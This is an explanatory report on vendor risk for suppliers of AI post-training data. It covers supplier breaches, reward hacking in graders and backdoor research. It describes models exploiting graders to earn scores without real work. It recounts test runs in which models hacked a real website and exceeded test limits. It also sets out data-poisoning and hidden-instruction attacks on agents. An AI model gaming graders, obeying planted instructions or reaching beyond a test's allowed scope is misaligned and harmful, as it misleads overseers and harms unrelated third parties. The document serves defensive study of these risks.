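# Vendor risk management standards for suppliers of AI post-training data

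## What do suppliers of post-training data do, and what do labs entrust to them?

Vendor risk management, or third-party risk management, is an organisation's process for choosing suppliers, agreeing contracts with them, monitoring them and ending the relationship. Banks, armed forces and cloud companies have long experience of it. More recently, AI labs, the companies that build large AI models, have begun buying much of their post-training data, the material that turns a raw language model into a useful one, from outside firms. These suppliers range from firms with a dozen employees to firms valued in the billions. Between them, they see a good deal of information that the labs would rather keep confidential.

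### From raw model to useful model

A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous quantity of text. The resulting model contains a lot of knowledge but is awkward to use. It may continue a question with more questions, because questions on the internet sometimes appear in lists. In the later stages, called post-training, the lab shapes the model's skills and conduct with examples, ratings and scored tasks.

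The simplest material is the worked example, in which an expert writes a request and a good answer to it, and the lab trains the model to produce that answer. For ratings, a person picks the best of two or more answers written by the model. The lab can use many thousands of these choices to train a second model to predict people's preferences, then use its predictions as scores for training the first. Brendan Foody runs Mercor, a company that recruits experts for labs. In Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, a talk from mid-2026, he dates the crowdsourced version of this work to about 2020 and says that by 2024 labs were moving from low-skilled crowd workers to engineers, lawyers, doctors and bankers.

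In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts a task, a grader (a program or another model) scores the attempt, and training strengthens whatever behavior earned a high score. This doesn't require an example answer for the model to imitate. The attempt takes place in an RL environment, a simulated workplace that includes files, applications and the actions the model can take.

Barber and Denain, writing for the research institute Epoch AI around the start of 2026, give the example of a software repository, the folder that holds a program's code and its history. The supplier takes a repository at a point when the program has a bug and fails some of its automatic tests (for example, a billing function miscounts leap years). It packs the repository into a container, a small simulated computer with its own operating system and tools. The model receives a written instruction to fix the bug,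 then opens files, runs commands and edits code, perhaps for dozens of steps, until it stops. The grader then runs the tests. The attempt scores 1 if the tests that used to fail now pass and the others still pass, and 0 otherwise.

Training then uses the score to change the model. Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two succeed, so the average score is 0.25. In one common family of methods, each success gets a mark of 1 − 0.25 = +0.75 and each failure gets 0 − 0.25 = −0.25 (some versions also divide by the spread of the scores). Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the steps in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every mark is zero and the model learns nothing. Task difficulty therefore matters commercially, and several people told Barber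 and Denain that they wanted a pass rate of at least 2 or 3 per cent, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts.

In this loop, nobody has to look at how the model fixed the bug. Only the score affects the weights, so whoever writes the grader determines what the model learns, sometimes unintentionally. For example, the model may find a way to earn the score without doing the work, which is called reward hacking.

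Coding tasks are easy to mass-produce. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes SWE-rebench, a public pipeline that began with 450,000 proposed code changes from the code-sharing site GitHub and kept 21,336 tasks after filtering and test runs to confirm that the known fix repaired the failing tests. Most office work has no test suite, so experts write a rubric, a list of what a good answer must contain, which a grading model can apply. For one legal environment, Foody says, lawyers from large firms wrote up a scenario from a real project and outlined all the messages and files that would go with it. Mercor then loaded these into copies of Google's office applications. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a test of tax work, has 1,789 files across 50 environments.

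### Who the suppliers are

Mercor, Surge, Turing, Handshake and Scale are data vendors that sell labs human-made or human-checked examples, ratings, rubrics and tasks. They mainly provide large numbers of people at short notice. Dina (2026), in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among Mercor's customers. In November 2026 Mercor announced $750 million of new funding at a $20 billion valuation, and Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, put its network at more than five million experts. Deutscher (2026), in *Training data provider Snorkel AI raises $350M at $3.5B valuation*, reported a large funding round for another supplier in September.

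Scale used to be the biggest name among suppliers of post-training data, with revenue above $1.4 billion in 2024. Then Meta absorbed most of it. According to Kourabi and Patel, several other labs largely stopped buying from Scale so that Meta would not see the data they wanted most. The labs did not need an audit to recognize this vendor risk.

Environment providers build or run simulated settings for training or testing a lab's models. Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 such startups in January 2026, nearly all with fewer than 20 employees and at most three customers. Some copy websites such as DoorDash so that models can practise clicking through them, and OpenAI has bought hundreds of these copies. Others, like Mechanize, concentrate on software engineering. Still others, like the security firm Irregular, run tests more than they sell training material. They place a lab's model, sometimes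 before its release, in a simulated network or company and report what it can do.

Data vendors and environment providers are becoming harder to tell apart. The older data vendors now sell environments too, and in 2026 Mercor bought Deeptune, whose team had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications.

Suppliers of post-training data have their own suppliers. Dina (2026), in *Paris startup OOAK passes a $100m revenue run rate*, reports OOAK's own account of its business. The firm licenses emails, chats, documents and code from companies with 50 to 500 employees and turns them into environments for American labs. It pays $50,000 to $1 million a deal, and about 70 companies have signed up, including law and finance firms. OOAK says its software replaces each person's name with a consistent substitute, staff then remove identifying details, and the source company approves a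 sample before anything goes to a lab.

A few terms from older industries fit this chain. A supplier is a firm that sells goods or services to the organisation whose risk is in question, here usually a lab. A subcontractor is a firm or person the supplier engages to do part of the work. In an audit, the customer or someone it trusts checks whether the supplier does what it promised. A certificate is an assessor's written statement that a supplier met a given standard at a given time. Flow-down means passing a customer's requirements on to subcontractors through a contract term (a flow-down clause) that obliges the supplier to impose them. For instance, a lab may care whether a law firm had the right to license emails about its clients. If the lab has no contract with the law firm, the obvious way to address this is through a clause in its contract with OOAK.

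### What labs pay, and who else is buying

Most of what outsiders know about prices comes from people in the trade. Barber and Denain heard from 18 of them, nine by call and nine by text or email, at environment startups, younger labs and the leading labs. The sample is small and anonymous, and the sellers in it have an interest in how the market looks, but the accounts agree fairly well on the main numbers. One founder said contracts often reach seven figures a quarter or more, while a researcher at a younger lab had seen $300,000 to $500,000. Several people put a single task at $200 to $2,000, with $20,000 possible but rare. A simple copy of a website cost about $20,000, and a faithful copy of an application as complicated as Slack, the chat program, cost around $300,000.

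The highest prices seem to have risen since. Foody said in mid-2026 that customers were paying $2,000 a task for legal environments, that task prices overall ranged from $50 to $10,000, and that some leading labs might buy 50,000 tasks a month. At $2,000 each, 50,000 tasks would come to $100 million a month, and Mercor's total revenue in June was running at about $167 million a month, so either most of the tasks cost much less or orders of that size are unusual. *SemiAnalysis最新对谈*, 许's Chinese-language account of a discussion among analysts at the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports five-figure prices for single high-quality software tasks.

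The same analysts expected the labs' data budgets for 2026 to exceed $10 billion, but the suppliers' known revenues fall well short of that. Mercor's annualized revenue had reached $2 billion by June, and Kourabi and Patel believed in January that Surge's was near $1 billion. Handshake, which began as a job site for students, had reached about $1 billion from AI work, according to 虎嗅网's *一家校园招聘平台，一年多出10亿美元的AI训练生意* (2026). The remaining $6 billion or so would have to go to smaller suppliers and the labs' own data teams, unless the estimate is too high. Even $10 billion is modest beside computing costs. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Epoch AI's Josh You, finds that Anthropic alone spent nearly that much on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

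Suppliers pay out much of their revenue. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91 per cent of it from companies that build foundation models, and paid roughly two thirds of the total to its contractors, according to a report by The Information cited in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026). Handshake keeps about $300 million of its $1 billion in revenue. Suppliers have to pay for security staff and outside assessors from what is left, and a demanding audit could be a serious expense for a startup of fifteen people.

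Suppliers also sell the same product to several customers. Two founders independently told Barber and Denain that an exclusive environment costs four to five times as much as one the supplier may resell. According to Foody, Mercor has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on ready-made datasets to sell to multiple customers. It assigns exclusive work to separate, closed-off teams. One supplier can therefore work on several rival labs' plans at once, with internal barriers between the teams.

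Some of those rivals are Chinese. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reported in November 2026 that Mercor hopes to win Chinese model developers as clients. Chinese labs already accounted for about 2 per cent of Mercor's second-quarter revenue, according to the newsletter Roko's Basilisk, which drew on Forbes. Forbes estimated that the six largest Chinese labs spend roughly $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms. The estimate is uncertain because it came from two entrepreneurs in the business, who relied on market estimates by executives at Tencent and ByteDance. It also covers more than RL environments, as EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* notes.

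### What a supplier may hold

No two contracts are alike, and a firm that copies shopping websites needs far less from a lab than one that tests its next model. Across the trade, a supplier may have:

- Labelling instructions and rubrics. These tell experts what a good answer looks like, and so they show what the lab wants its next model to do and where the present one fails. Barber and Denain name the confidentiality of training priorities as one reason labs build environments in-house.
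- Technical know-how from the lab. Kourabi and Patel report that Anthropic, often a startup's first customer, has in some cases given suppliers tips on building environments. They also believe it requires most of them to use particular sandbox frameworks (software for running a model's actions in isolation).
- Access to models. Before delivering tasks, Mercor runs the model it is trying to improve about ten times on a task and checks whether the scores make sense. If that model is unreleased, the supplier needs early access to it, unless the lab does the runs itself.
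- Credentials, meaning passwords and the digital keys that let one program use another. Anyone who works on a lab's platform for outside workers, such as OpenAI's Feather, needs some form of login.
- Workers' personal data. A firm that recruits and pays specialists will typically collect identity documents, tax forms and bank details, and often recorded interviews.
- Other companies' records, in OOAK's case years of office correspondence.
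- Write access to what a model learns from. The supplier's examples, tasks and graders go into training, and a lab that buys thousands of them a month is unlikely to read each one closely.

The last item has little to do with confidentiality, since a supplier could keep every file secure and still deliver a grader that rewards the wrong thing. The supplier may not know what harm the grader would cause, because environment companies often cannot tell how a lab uses what they build.

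### Three kinds of harm

A lab loses secrets when its methods, models, data or workers' details reach someone who should not have them. The thief may be a criminal, a competitor or an employee who changes jobs. In *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, Nolan (2026) covers a breach that may have exposed customers' datasets and information about their unannounced projects.

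A supplier's training material is corrupted when it teaches the model something the lab did not intend. This can happen by accident, such as when a tired expert pastes in a chatbot's answers or a test is carelessly written, or deliberately, such as when an intruder edits a file. The fault can also remain after the contract ends. Kourabi and Patel note that labs reuse purchased environments for later models and feed the logs of old runs back into other stages of training. An intruder with a single stolen login could cause loss by copying files and corruption by changing them.

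The escape of a model's actions from a simulated setting is the least familiar of the three. An environment is supposed to be isolated, so its emails go nowhere and the servers under attack are dummies. If someone leaves a network connection open, or a made-up web address turns out to belong to somebody, the model's next command reaches a real machine, as in the incidents involving Irregular. The injured party may then be someone who has never dealt with the lab or its supplier.

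## What has already gone wrong at these suppliers?

Between June 2025 and October 2026, five incidents at companies that supply the AI industry became public. In most of them, confidential information leaked or an outsider gained access. In one, a model that was supposed to attack a simulated company broke into a real website.

### Scale AI's open documents and new owner

Business Insider reported in June 2025 that Scale AI kept training instructions for customers such as Google, Meta and xAI in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open, including some marked confidential. Scale said it was investigating and had switched off public sharing in its systems. The practice was careless, but it may have arisen because documents that open without a login save a lot of time for a firm that takes on thousands of temporary workers.

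A bigger worry for Scale's customers that month was Meta's agreement to pay close to $15 billion for 49 per cent of the company, reported in The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, was also moving to Meta. Customers who did not want Meta to see their data had no vote on the sale and could only leave. Reuters reported that Google, then Scale's largest customer, planned to leave. OpenAI also wound down its work with Scale.

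### How the attackers reached Mercor

The attack on Mercor began two steps up its software supply chain, when a group known as TeamPCP tampered with Trivy, a free program that scans software for known security flaws. A Trivy scan was part of the automated build system that tests and publishes new code for LiteLLM, a free library that developers use to connect their applications to models from different AI companies.

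LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer later explained in *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) how that scan exposed the company's publishing passwords. They said the build system did not "pin" Trivy, meaning fix the exact version to use, so it ran a doctored copy. All the build steps shared one environment, and the long-lived passwords for publishing LiteLLM were stored there as environment variables, which are settings that any program running in the same environment can read. The doctored scanner read them, and TeamPCP could then publish software under LiteLLM's name.

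On 24 March 2026, at 10:39 UTC, the attackers uploaded version 1.82.7 of LiteLLM to PyPI, the public repository for Python packages, and version 1.82.8 soon after. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), they apparently bypassed the company's release process and uploaded the files directly. LiteLLM's public source code did not contain the malicious code, so customers could not have found it by reading the source.

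The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) describes a slight difference between the two versions. In 1.82.7, the malicious code ran when a program loaded the affected part of LiteLLM. In 1.82.8, it ran every time Python started on the machine, even for programs that didn't use LiteLLM. In both versions, it collected whatever credentials it could find (database passwords, cloud account keys, keys for logging in to other machines), encrypted them and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own.

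LiteLLM dates the attack on its package to 24 March, and Mercor dates the intrusion into its own systems to the same day. The Next Web wrongly dates these events to 27 March, and says the first lawsuit gives that date too. Datadog Security Labs reports that TeamPCP attacked LiteLLM on 24 March and a different package, a telephone toolkit called Telnyx, on 27 March, which probably explains the confusion.

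Accounts also differ on how long the poisoned versions stayed available. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes, and news reports have repeated that figure. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) puts the time from upload to quarantine at 2 hours 32 minutes. A user reported the malware after 1 hour 19 minutes, and PyPI blocked it 1 hour 12 minutes later.

The download numbers fit PyPI's figure of 152 minutes better than the 40-minute figure. People normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute, which would give about 68,000 installations of all versions in 40 minutes. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the poisoned versions alone. Over 152 minutes, the usual total would be about 260,000, and the poisoned versions would make up a little under half of it. That is a plausible share for users whose systems fetch the newest release automatically.

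Even two and a half hours is short, and a company could have escaped by being slow. LiteLLM's ready-made container image pins its packages, so customers who ran it were safe. PyPI suggests a "cooldown", a setting that refuses any package newer than, say, three days. With that setting, Mercor's machines would never have installed either version. (The drawback is that urgent security fixes also arrive three days late unless someone makes an exception for them.)

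### What the intruder took

Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), a letter to affected experts dated 25 June, says the malware let an intruder into some of the company's systems between 24 and 30 March and confirms that the intruder downloaded data. The letter describes LiteLLM as a code-scanning tool, but that description better fits Trivy.

Mercor says it detected and blocked the activity quickly. Six days may be quick for a data breach, but it is long enough to copy 4 terabytes. That would require an average of about 60 megabits a second, which a good home internet connection can manage.

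On the same day, Mercor (2026) published the findings of its completed investigation with Google's Mandiant and other outside specialists. It said the intruder had taken sensitive information about "only a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts, and nothing about employees. Mercor also said the effect on customers' information was very limited, because many customers have the work done on their own platforms. It reported no evidence of fraud. Its listed improvements included regular changes of passwords and keys, outside penetration testing (hired specialists trying to break in) and round-the-clock monitoring. If the monitoring was new, its absence in March would help explain the six days.

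The larger figures come from people with a reason to exaggerate. Lapsus$, an extortion gang, said it had Mercor's data and put it up for auction. The Record's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM* puts the gang's claim at hundreds of gigabytes. Nolan reports that it later rose to as much as four terabytes. The Next Web, drawing on the hackers and on court filings, breaks that down into 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database and roughly three terabytes of recorded interviews and identity documents.

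Lapsus$ published samples that appeared to include internal chat messages, support tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. It therefore probably had some real data, but a handful of samples can't establish how much. Researchers at the security firm Wiz think TeamPCP had begun working with Lapsus$, which would explain how Lapsus$ came to auction data from TeamPCP's break-in.

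The figure of more than 40,000 victims comes from a complaint that Lisa Gill filed on 1 April, according to ClaimDepot's *Mercor class action alleges AI startup failed to protect data*. She filed it two days after the intruder's last known access, while Mercor was still working out what had been taken, so the number can hardly be a careful count. It doesn't contradict Mercor, because 40,000 is 0.8 per cent of five million people, which a company might well call a very limited subset.

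The labs cared most about their own material. The Next Web, following reporting by Wired, said the breach might have exposed how customers select data, what they tell labellers to do and how they plan their training. Mercor has not confirmed this publicly. It gave each customer only the findings about that customer. This is normal and protects confidentiality, but it meant that no lab could tell from its briefing how much a rival had lost, or whether the rival's files revealed anything about the lab's own material.

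Mercor's two statements cover only what the intruder copied, not whether the intruder changed anything. That question matters more for Mercor than for a bank's supplier, because Mercor's files include tasks and graders used to train models, and if a grader were edited, there would be no victim to notify.

### Who left and who sued

Meta paused its work with Mercor within days. At first the only source for this was Wired's reporting, and TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* noted that Meta had made no public comment. Meta has since ended the relationship as a result of its security review, according to Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*, which is undated but quotes Mercor's June findings. Dina also wrote in July that Mercor had lost Meta as a customer because of the breach.

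This is hard to reconcile with Mercor's statement on 25 June that "all frontier labs have increased their work with us". Mercor may not count Meta as a frontier lab, or it may have meant only the labs that were still customers.

The other labs reacted less strongly. According to The Next Web, OpenAI investigated but kept its projects going, Google was assessing the damage, and Anthropic did not comment publicly. All three were still customers in July. In November, Mercor was valued at twice what it had been before the breach. Losing Meta must have hurt, but the breach did not do much damage to Mercor's overall standing in the market. A lab may not feel able to leave over a breach that has already happened if it has a training run under way and depends on one network of specialist doctors and lawyers.

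The workers had fewer options, and some sued. HR Dive found at least four proposed class actions in federal court in Northern California in April, all by independent contractors who had used Mercor to get work. Bindley (2026), in the Wall Street Journal article *USA*, put the number of class actions at seven or more later that month. According to the website ComplianceHub.Wiki, a further complaint in Texas also names LiteLLM's maker and Delve, the startup behind LiteLLM's security certificates.

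Some of the suits go beyond the breach. Teiss reports allegations that Mercor monitored contractors, passed their data to clients and trained AI systems on their interview recordings without properly informing them. *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, includes AI proctoring and software that captures screenshots among its examples of the alleged monitoring. Mercor denies the claims, calls them speculative and says it follows the law. If the allegations are true, the company held far more data about its workers than it needed to pay them, so the thieves had more to take.

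### How outsiders reached Claude Mythos Preview

The Mercor breach may have helped someone get into a different company's systems. In April 2026, outsiders reached Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic was withholding from the general public, through a vendor's environment. They reportedly used the access of someone who worked for a contractor, then guessed the model's location from Anthropic's naming patterns, which the Mercor breach had exposed.

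If that account is right, neither weakness would have been enough alone. Knowing how a lab names its models is useless without access, and few companies would think to treat a naming pattern as secret. The contractor's access was presumably genuine, so checking whether the vendor required strong passwords would have found no problem. The problem was that a login issued for one job could apparently open an unrelated model.

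The case also makes it harder to estimate the harm from a breach. Mercor could truthfully say that the effect on a customer's information was very limited, but even a small piece of that information could matter a great deal to someone with a login through another vendor. Anthropic could have recognized this only by considering what Mercor had lost together with what the other vendor's contractors could access.

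### Fireworks AI and the drivers' licences

Fireworks AI hosts AI models for other businesses and is not mainly a supplier of training data, but its breach was similar. On 6 October 2026 it reported that someone had misused its internal credentials, according to a lawsuit summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Sued Over Uber Driver Data Breach* (2026). The complaint also cites Fireworks as saying that the intruder reached environment variables in some customers' accounts, including their digital keys. TeamPCP had also stolen LiteLLM's publishing passwords from environment variables.

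One of the customers was Uber. The intruder reached images of drivers' licences and information extracted from them. A former driver, Michal Komorski, sued Fireworks, the only defendant, on 17 November on behalf of himself and others. He alleges that he had uploaded his licence to Uber to prove his identity and that Fireworks was responsible for controlling access to the cloud storage that held it.

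Komorski dealt with Uber, but the loss happened at Uber's supplier. The experts whose interviews Mercor stored at least knew they had signed up with Mercor. The customers' keys are the more worrying detail for labs, because an intruder who has them may be able to enter the customers' own systems, and to the customers this access can look like the supplier's normal work.

### Irregular's test reaches a real company

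Irregular had a problem unrelated to theft. In one of the firm's more elaborate pre-release tests, the model helps a malicious employee of a fictional medium-sized company get at sensitive records. It has to explore the company's simulated network, find private keys, extract data from a database and avoid detection.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that the firm's engineers made up a name for the simulated target company, and that the firm normally checks such names against real businesses and websites. This time it missed an obscure domain with the same name. The model's instructions gave the target's name and internal addresses, and in nearly every run the model went to those addresses. But the test environment was connected to the internet, and in a handful of runs models also targeted the real domain.

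The real site had poor security. Models exploited its weaknesses, extracted credentials and got into a production database. In one run, a model went to another site with a similar name and collected credentials that someone had posted publicly.

Models from three labs were involved. One customer disclosed the problem on 30 July 2026. OpenAI, which had learned of it from Irregular on 29 July, disclosed it on 4 August (OpenAI, 2026). Its disclosure adds that the test told OpenAI's models they had no internet access. A model that believes this has good reason to treat any website it can reach as part of the exercise. The false instruction therefore removed what might have been the last safeguard, that a model would recognise a stranger's website and stop.

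OpenAI and Irregular agree on most of what happened. Both attribute the incident to a setup error and a coincidence of names, and both say the attack did not require great skill. OpenAI describes a basic vulnerability, and Irregular says most leading models would have found the site easy to exploit.

The two companies' accounts differ on the network connection. OpenAI says the tests were "intended to be isolated from the internet" and the connection was a misconfiguration. Irregular also says the access was unintentional, but it defends controlled internet access in general, arguing that real attackers use the internet and a test without it is less realistic. It then promises a clearer process for agreeing each test's setup with customers "to prevent future misunderstandings". That reads as if the parties had never written down precisely enough whether the connection should be on, though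 neither company says so directly.

Irregular also says that its customers' separate disclosures all concern one fault in a single scenario. That is a fair account of the cause, but it is less reassuring to labs, because it means one supplier's mistake was enough to involve several competitors.

The firm's figures help explain why it took so long to notice the incidents. It runs at least thousands of simulations before a model's release and usually has 48 to 72 hours to deliver results. The incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, mostly after hundreds of steps. At a rate of exactly 1 in 10,000, a batch of 5,000 runs would have a 39 per cent chance of containing at least one incident, and a reviewer who read 100 randomly chosen transcripts in full would have a 1 per cent chance of finding one.

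Automatic alarms don't help much in a hacking test, because nearly everything the model is supposed to do looks like an attack. Irregular says existing monitoring tools flag most of the legitimate activity. Checking the network connection would probably have worked better. Trying to open an ordinary website from inside the environment takes a few seconds and would have shown that the isolation had failed, whatever the models went on to do.

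At about the same time, the British government's AI Security Institute ran a test in which, according to OpenAI, it deliberately left internet access on so that models could download tools. It told the models which networks they were allowed to attack but not how they could use the wider internet. The institute later counted 19 events in which models went beyond the test's limits. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved another lab's models. In one, Sol used an access token that the other lab's model had left exposed on the internet.

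The institute started the test on 25 July. On 28 July its security monitoring detected unusual data transfers, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. In this case, network traffic revealed what the models were doing. The institute had set the boundaries too loosely even though it was a public body with no commercial deadline.

Irregular has since disabled the faulty test, notified the affected parties and set up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment. It intends to recheck fictional names before each run, because someone can register a matching domain after the test is built. It has also promised an open white paper on safe testing, and OpenAI said it would contribute.

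OpenAI announced a review of its rules for outside testers, covering requests for internet access, the handling of credentials, monitoring, when to stop a test, and how quickly testers must report incidents. A lab would want most of those points settled before it gives a tester an unreleased model with its safeguards lowered. Irregular waited to publish its account until all the customers involved had commented.

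## Can faulty or poisoned data from a supplier damage a model?

Faulty data from a supplier can damage a model, and the usual cause is honest mistakes. Researchers who test graders find many defects, including in data that developers have already used for training. Sabotage also works in experiments, sometimes with only a few hundred bad examples, but nearly all of those experiments used small models. There appear to be no publicly known cases of sabotage by a data vendor.

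### Graders that pass bad work

If the automatic tests for the billing function that miscounts leap years check only 2024 and 2028, a model can pass them by correcting the rule or by adding a line that returns the right answer for those two years and leaves the rule broken. Either attempt scores 1. If two attempts out of eight correct the rule, two hard-code the answers and four fail, the average score is 0.5 and all four passing attempts get a mark of +0.5. Training then strengthens the cheating as much as the real repair. If cheating is easier, it will probably displace the real repair, because the model will find it more often in the next round.

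In *I Don't Want Your Janky Harness / Environment bro*, Auriel W, who has worked on RL for Google's Gemini models, describes common faults in RL environments, including hard-coded answers. In a customer-support environment, the grader may reward the model for marking a ticket as resolved, so the model learns to do that without solving the customer's problem. Faults can also penalize good work. If a simulated sales database returns records that are several minutes out of date, a model that makes sensible decisions based on them loses marks and learns to avoid the correct procedure.

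Auriel W complains to vendors that a broken environment steadily pushes the model in a wrong direction as well as adding noise, and that the lab may discover this only after it has spoiled a training run. Auriel W's rule of thumb is to fix the environment before blaming the model if more than 5 per cent of attempts fail because of the environment.

That is one frustrated buyer's view, but published audits support it. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) examined 873 recorded attempts from a set that developers had used to train an open coding model, SWE-agent-LM-32B. In 19.4 per cent of them, the patch passed the tests but behaved differently from the real fix on a case that the bug report described. Many of these may have been incomplete repairs rather than cheating, but the coding model still learned from them as correct answers.

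*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports a larger search, in which three leading models were told to cheat on 1,860 tasks from five public benchmarks without seeing the graders' code. They succeeded on 409 tasks (22 per cent). In Terminal-Bench 2.0, a widely used benchmark, 47 of the 89 tasks had a grader that a model could fool. Because the models were told to cheat, these figures measure how many graders are vulnerable, not how often an ordinary training run would exploit them. Neither audit covers the environments that vendors sell privately to labs, where the rate could be higher or lower.

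Vendors can supply fewer exploitable tasks without spending much. Using one-attempt attacks, *Auditing Reward Hackability* found 23 exploitable tasks out of 100 in one benchmark but only 2 out of 62 in another. Checking one of the public training sets cost $45.88 in model fees, less than a quarter of the price of one $200 task.

Rubrics have the same weakness. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared two grading models on medical and science questions. The weaker one agreed with a reference panel of graders 76 to 82 per cent of the time, and the stronger one 92 per cent. Training with the stronger grader produced less reward hacking, but throughout the run the model being trained still earned some credit that the panel would have refused.

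Repairing graders also helps. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on grader errors, describes a project that cut successful exploits from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent by strengthening its graders, while the model still solved as many tasks. The review found no repair that handles random, systematic and exploitable errors together.

The damage from learning to cheat on coding tasks may spread to a model's other behavior. *Auditing Reward Hackability* cites research in which models that learned reward hacking in production coding environments became misaligned more broadly, meaning that they acted against their developers' intentions in other ways.

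### Planting a backdoor

Accidental defects tend to turn up when someone looks for them, but a saboteur can choose a fault that ordinary testing will miss. In research, this fault is usually a backdoor, a behaviour that a model shows only when a particular trigger, such as a phrase or a name, appears in its input, so tests that don't include the trigger won't reveal it. The attacker poisons the training data by adding examples that pair the trigger with the unwanted behaviour.

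The nearest real case involved public data rather than a supplier's. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report from the think tank IAPS, describes how a security researcher called Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories. DeepSeek's R1 model learned from that text, and users could then get past its safety training.

The lack of a known case involving a vendor is only mildly reassuring, since a successful backdoor would go unnoticed. Still, a data vendor would risk its whole business by poisoning a customer's model. A contractor working for a foreign government, or an intruder like the one in Mercor's systems, seems a more likely saboteur than the vendor itself.

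*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested how much bad data an attacker would need. The researchers, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random word fragments. The attack succeeded if the model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

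The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text. Earlier research had usually assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make larger models harder to poison.

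These models were learning from bulk text, which data vendors mostly don't supply, and gibberish output is of limited use to an attacker. The researchers chose it because they could measure it without further training. A smaller experiment in the same paper is closer to a vendor's work. The team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, training the finished model further on selected examples, so that it would refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed them. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. A lab therefore can't rely on clean data from other purchases to dilute one bad delivery.

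Souly and colleagues mention infiltrated contractors as a possible route, but say there has been less research on how practical it is. They did not test whether a backdoor planted during pretraining would survive realistic post-training. In one of their experiments, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch to German.

### Poisoned environments

In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) used data much more like a vendor's product. The data consisted of recordings of AI agents serving customers in a simulated shop and browsing simulated websites. Developers train models to imitate such recordings. In the simplest attack, a supplier slips in recordings where the agent reads harmless-looking text, sends private information to the attacker's server, and then continues its task.

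With 4,000 clean shop recordings, adding 40 poisoned ones had no effect. Adding 80 made the model leak data on 1 per cent of tasks when the trigger was present, and adding 100 made it leak on 97 per cent. A developer who tested only 80 would have concluded that the poison was nearly harmless.

Another of their attacks poisons the environment instead of the recordings. The developer runs a strong model in the environment to generate recordings for training a smaller one. The attacker needs to control one part of that environment, such as a tool that appears to log compliance checks, and an environment provider has that control. The attacker hides an instruction in the tool's reply telling the model to send the user's details elsewhere. The strong model follows the instruction, its recording enters the training set, and the smaller model learns to do the same. Before training, the hidden instruction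 worked on the smaller model in 17 per cent of shop tasks and 41 per cent of web tasks. After training, those figures rose to 100 and 92 per cent.

The developer would have seen a good product, because most of the recordings were sound and the shop model's success at its proper tasks rose from 23 to 44 per cent. Screening models, which read the data and flag suspicious items, were not much help either. The best of four caught 69 per cent of the poisoned web recordings with no false alarms, but missed more than 370. On the shop recordings, the most sensitive one flagged 21 per cent of the poisoned items and half of the clean ones.

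Boisvert and colleagues also briefly trained a poisoned model with reinforcement learning on 200 clean tasks. Its task success rose from 35 to 45 per cent, and the backdoor still worked more than 99 per cent of the time. They attribute the backdoor's survival to graders that check only whether the task was completed. The grader's criteria would matter if the trigger appeared during training, but here it never did, so there were no leaks to penalise.

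The main tests used models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the attack also worked at 14 and 32 billion. Frontier labs train larger models on far more tasks and mix in safety training, and this experiment can't show how much of the backdoor would remain after that.

An attacker can also poison a model through reinforcement learning. *Fox in the Henhouse* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025), a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, describes an attacker who supplies an opponent for a model to practise against in Atari games. The opponent occasionally stands still for four moves as a trigger. If the model then stands still too, the opponent plays badly for a while and lets it score, so the model comes to associate freezing with reward. The attacker does not tamper with the model's scores or code.

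At a trigger rate of 3 per cent, the learner later froze when triggered between 31 and 91 per cent of the time, depending on the game, the training method and the type of network. Networks with a longer memory were easier to corrupt. In the boxing game, frequent use of the trigger cut the most susceptible learner's average score from 82.6 to 13.1. In another game, 128,000 more practice steps against normal opponents reduced the trigger's success rate only from 83 to 70 per cent.

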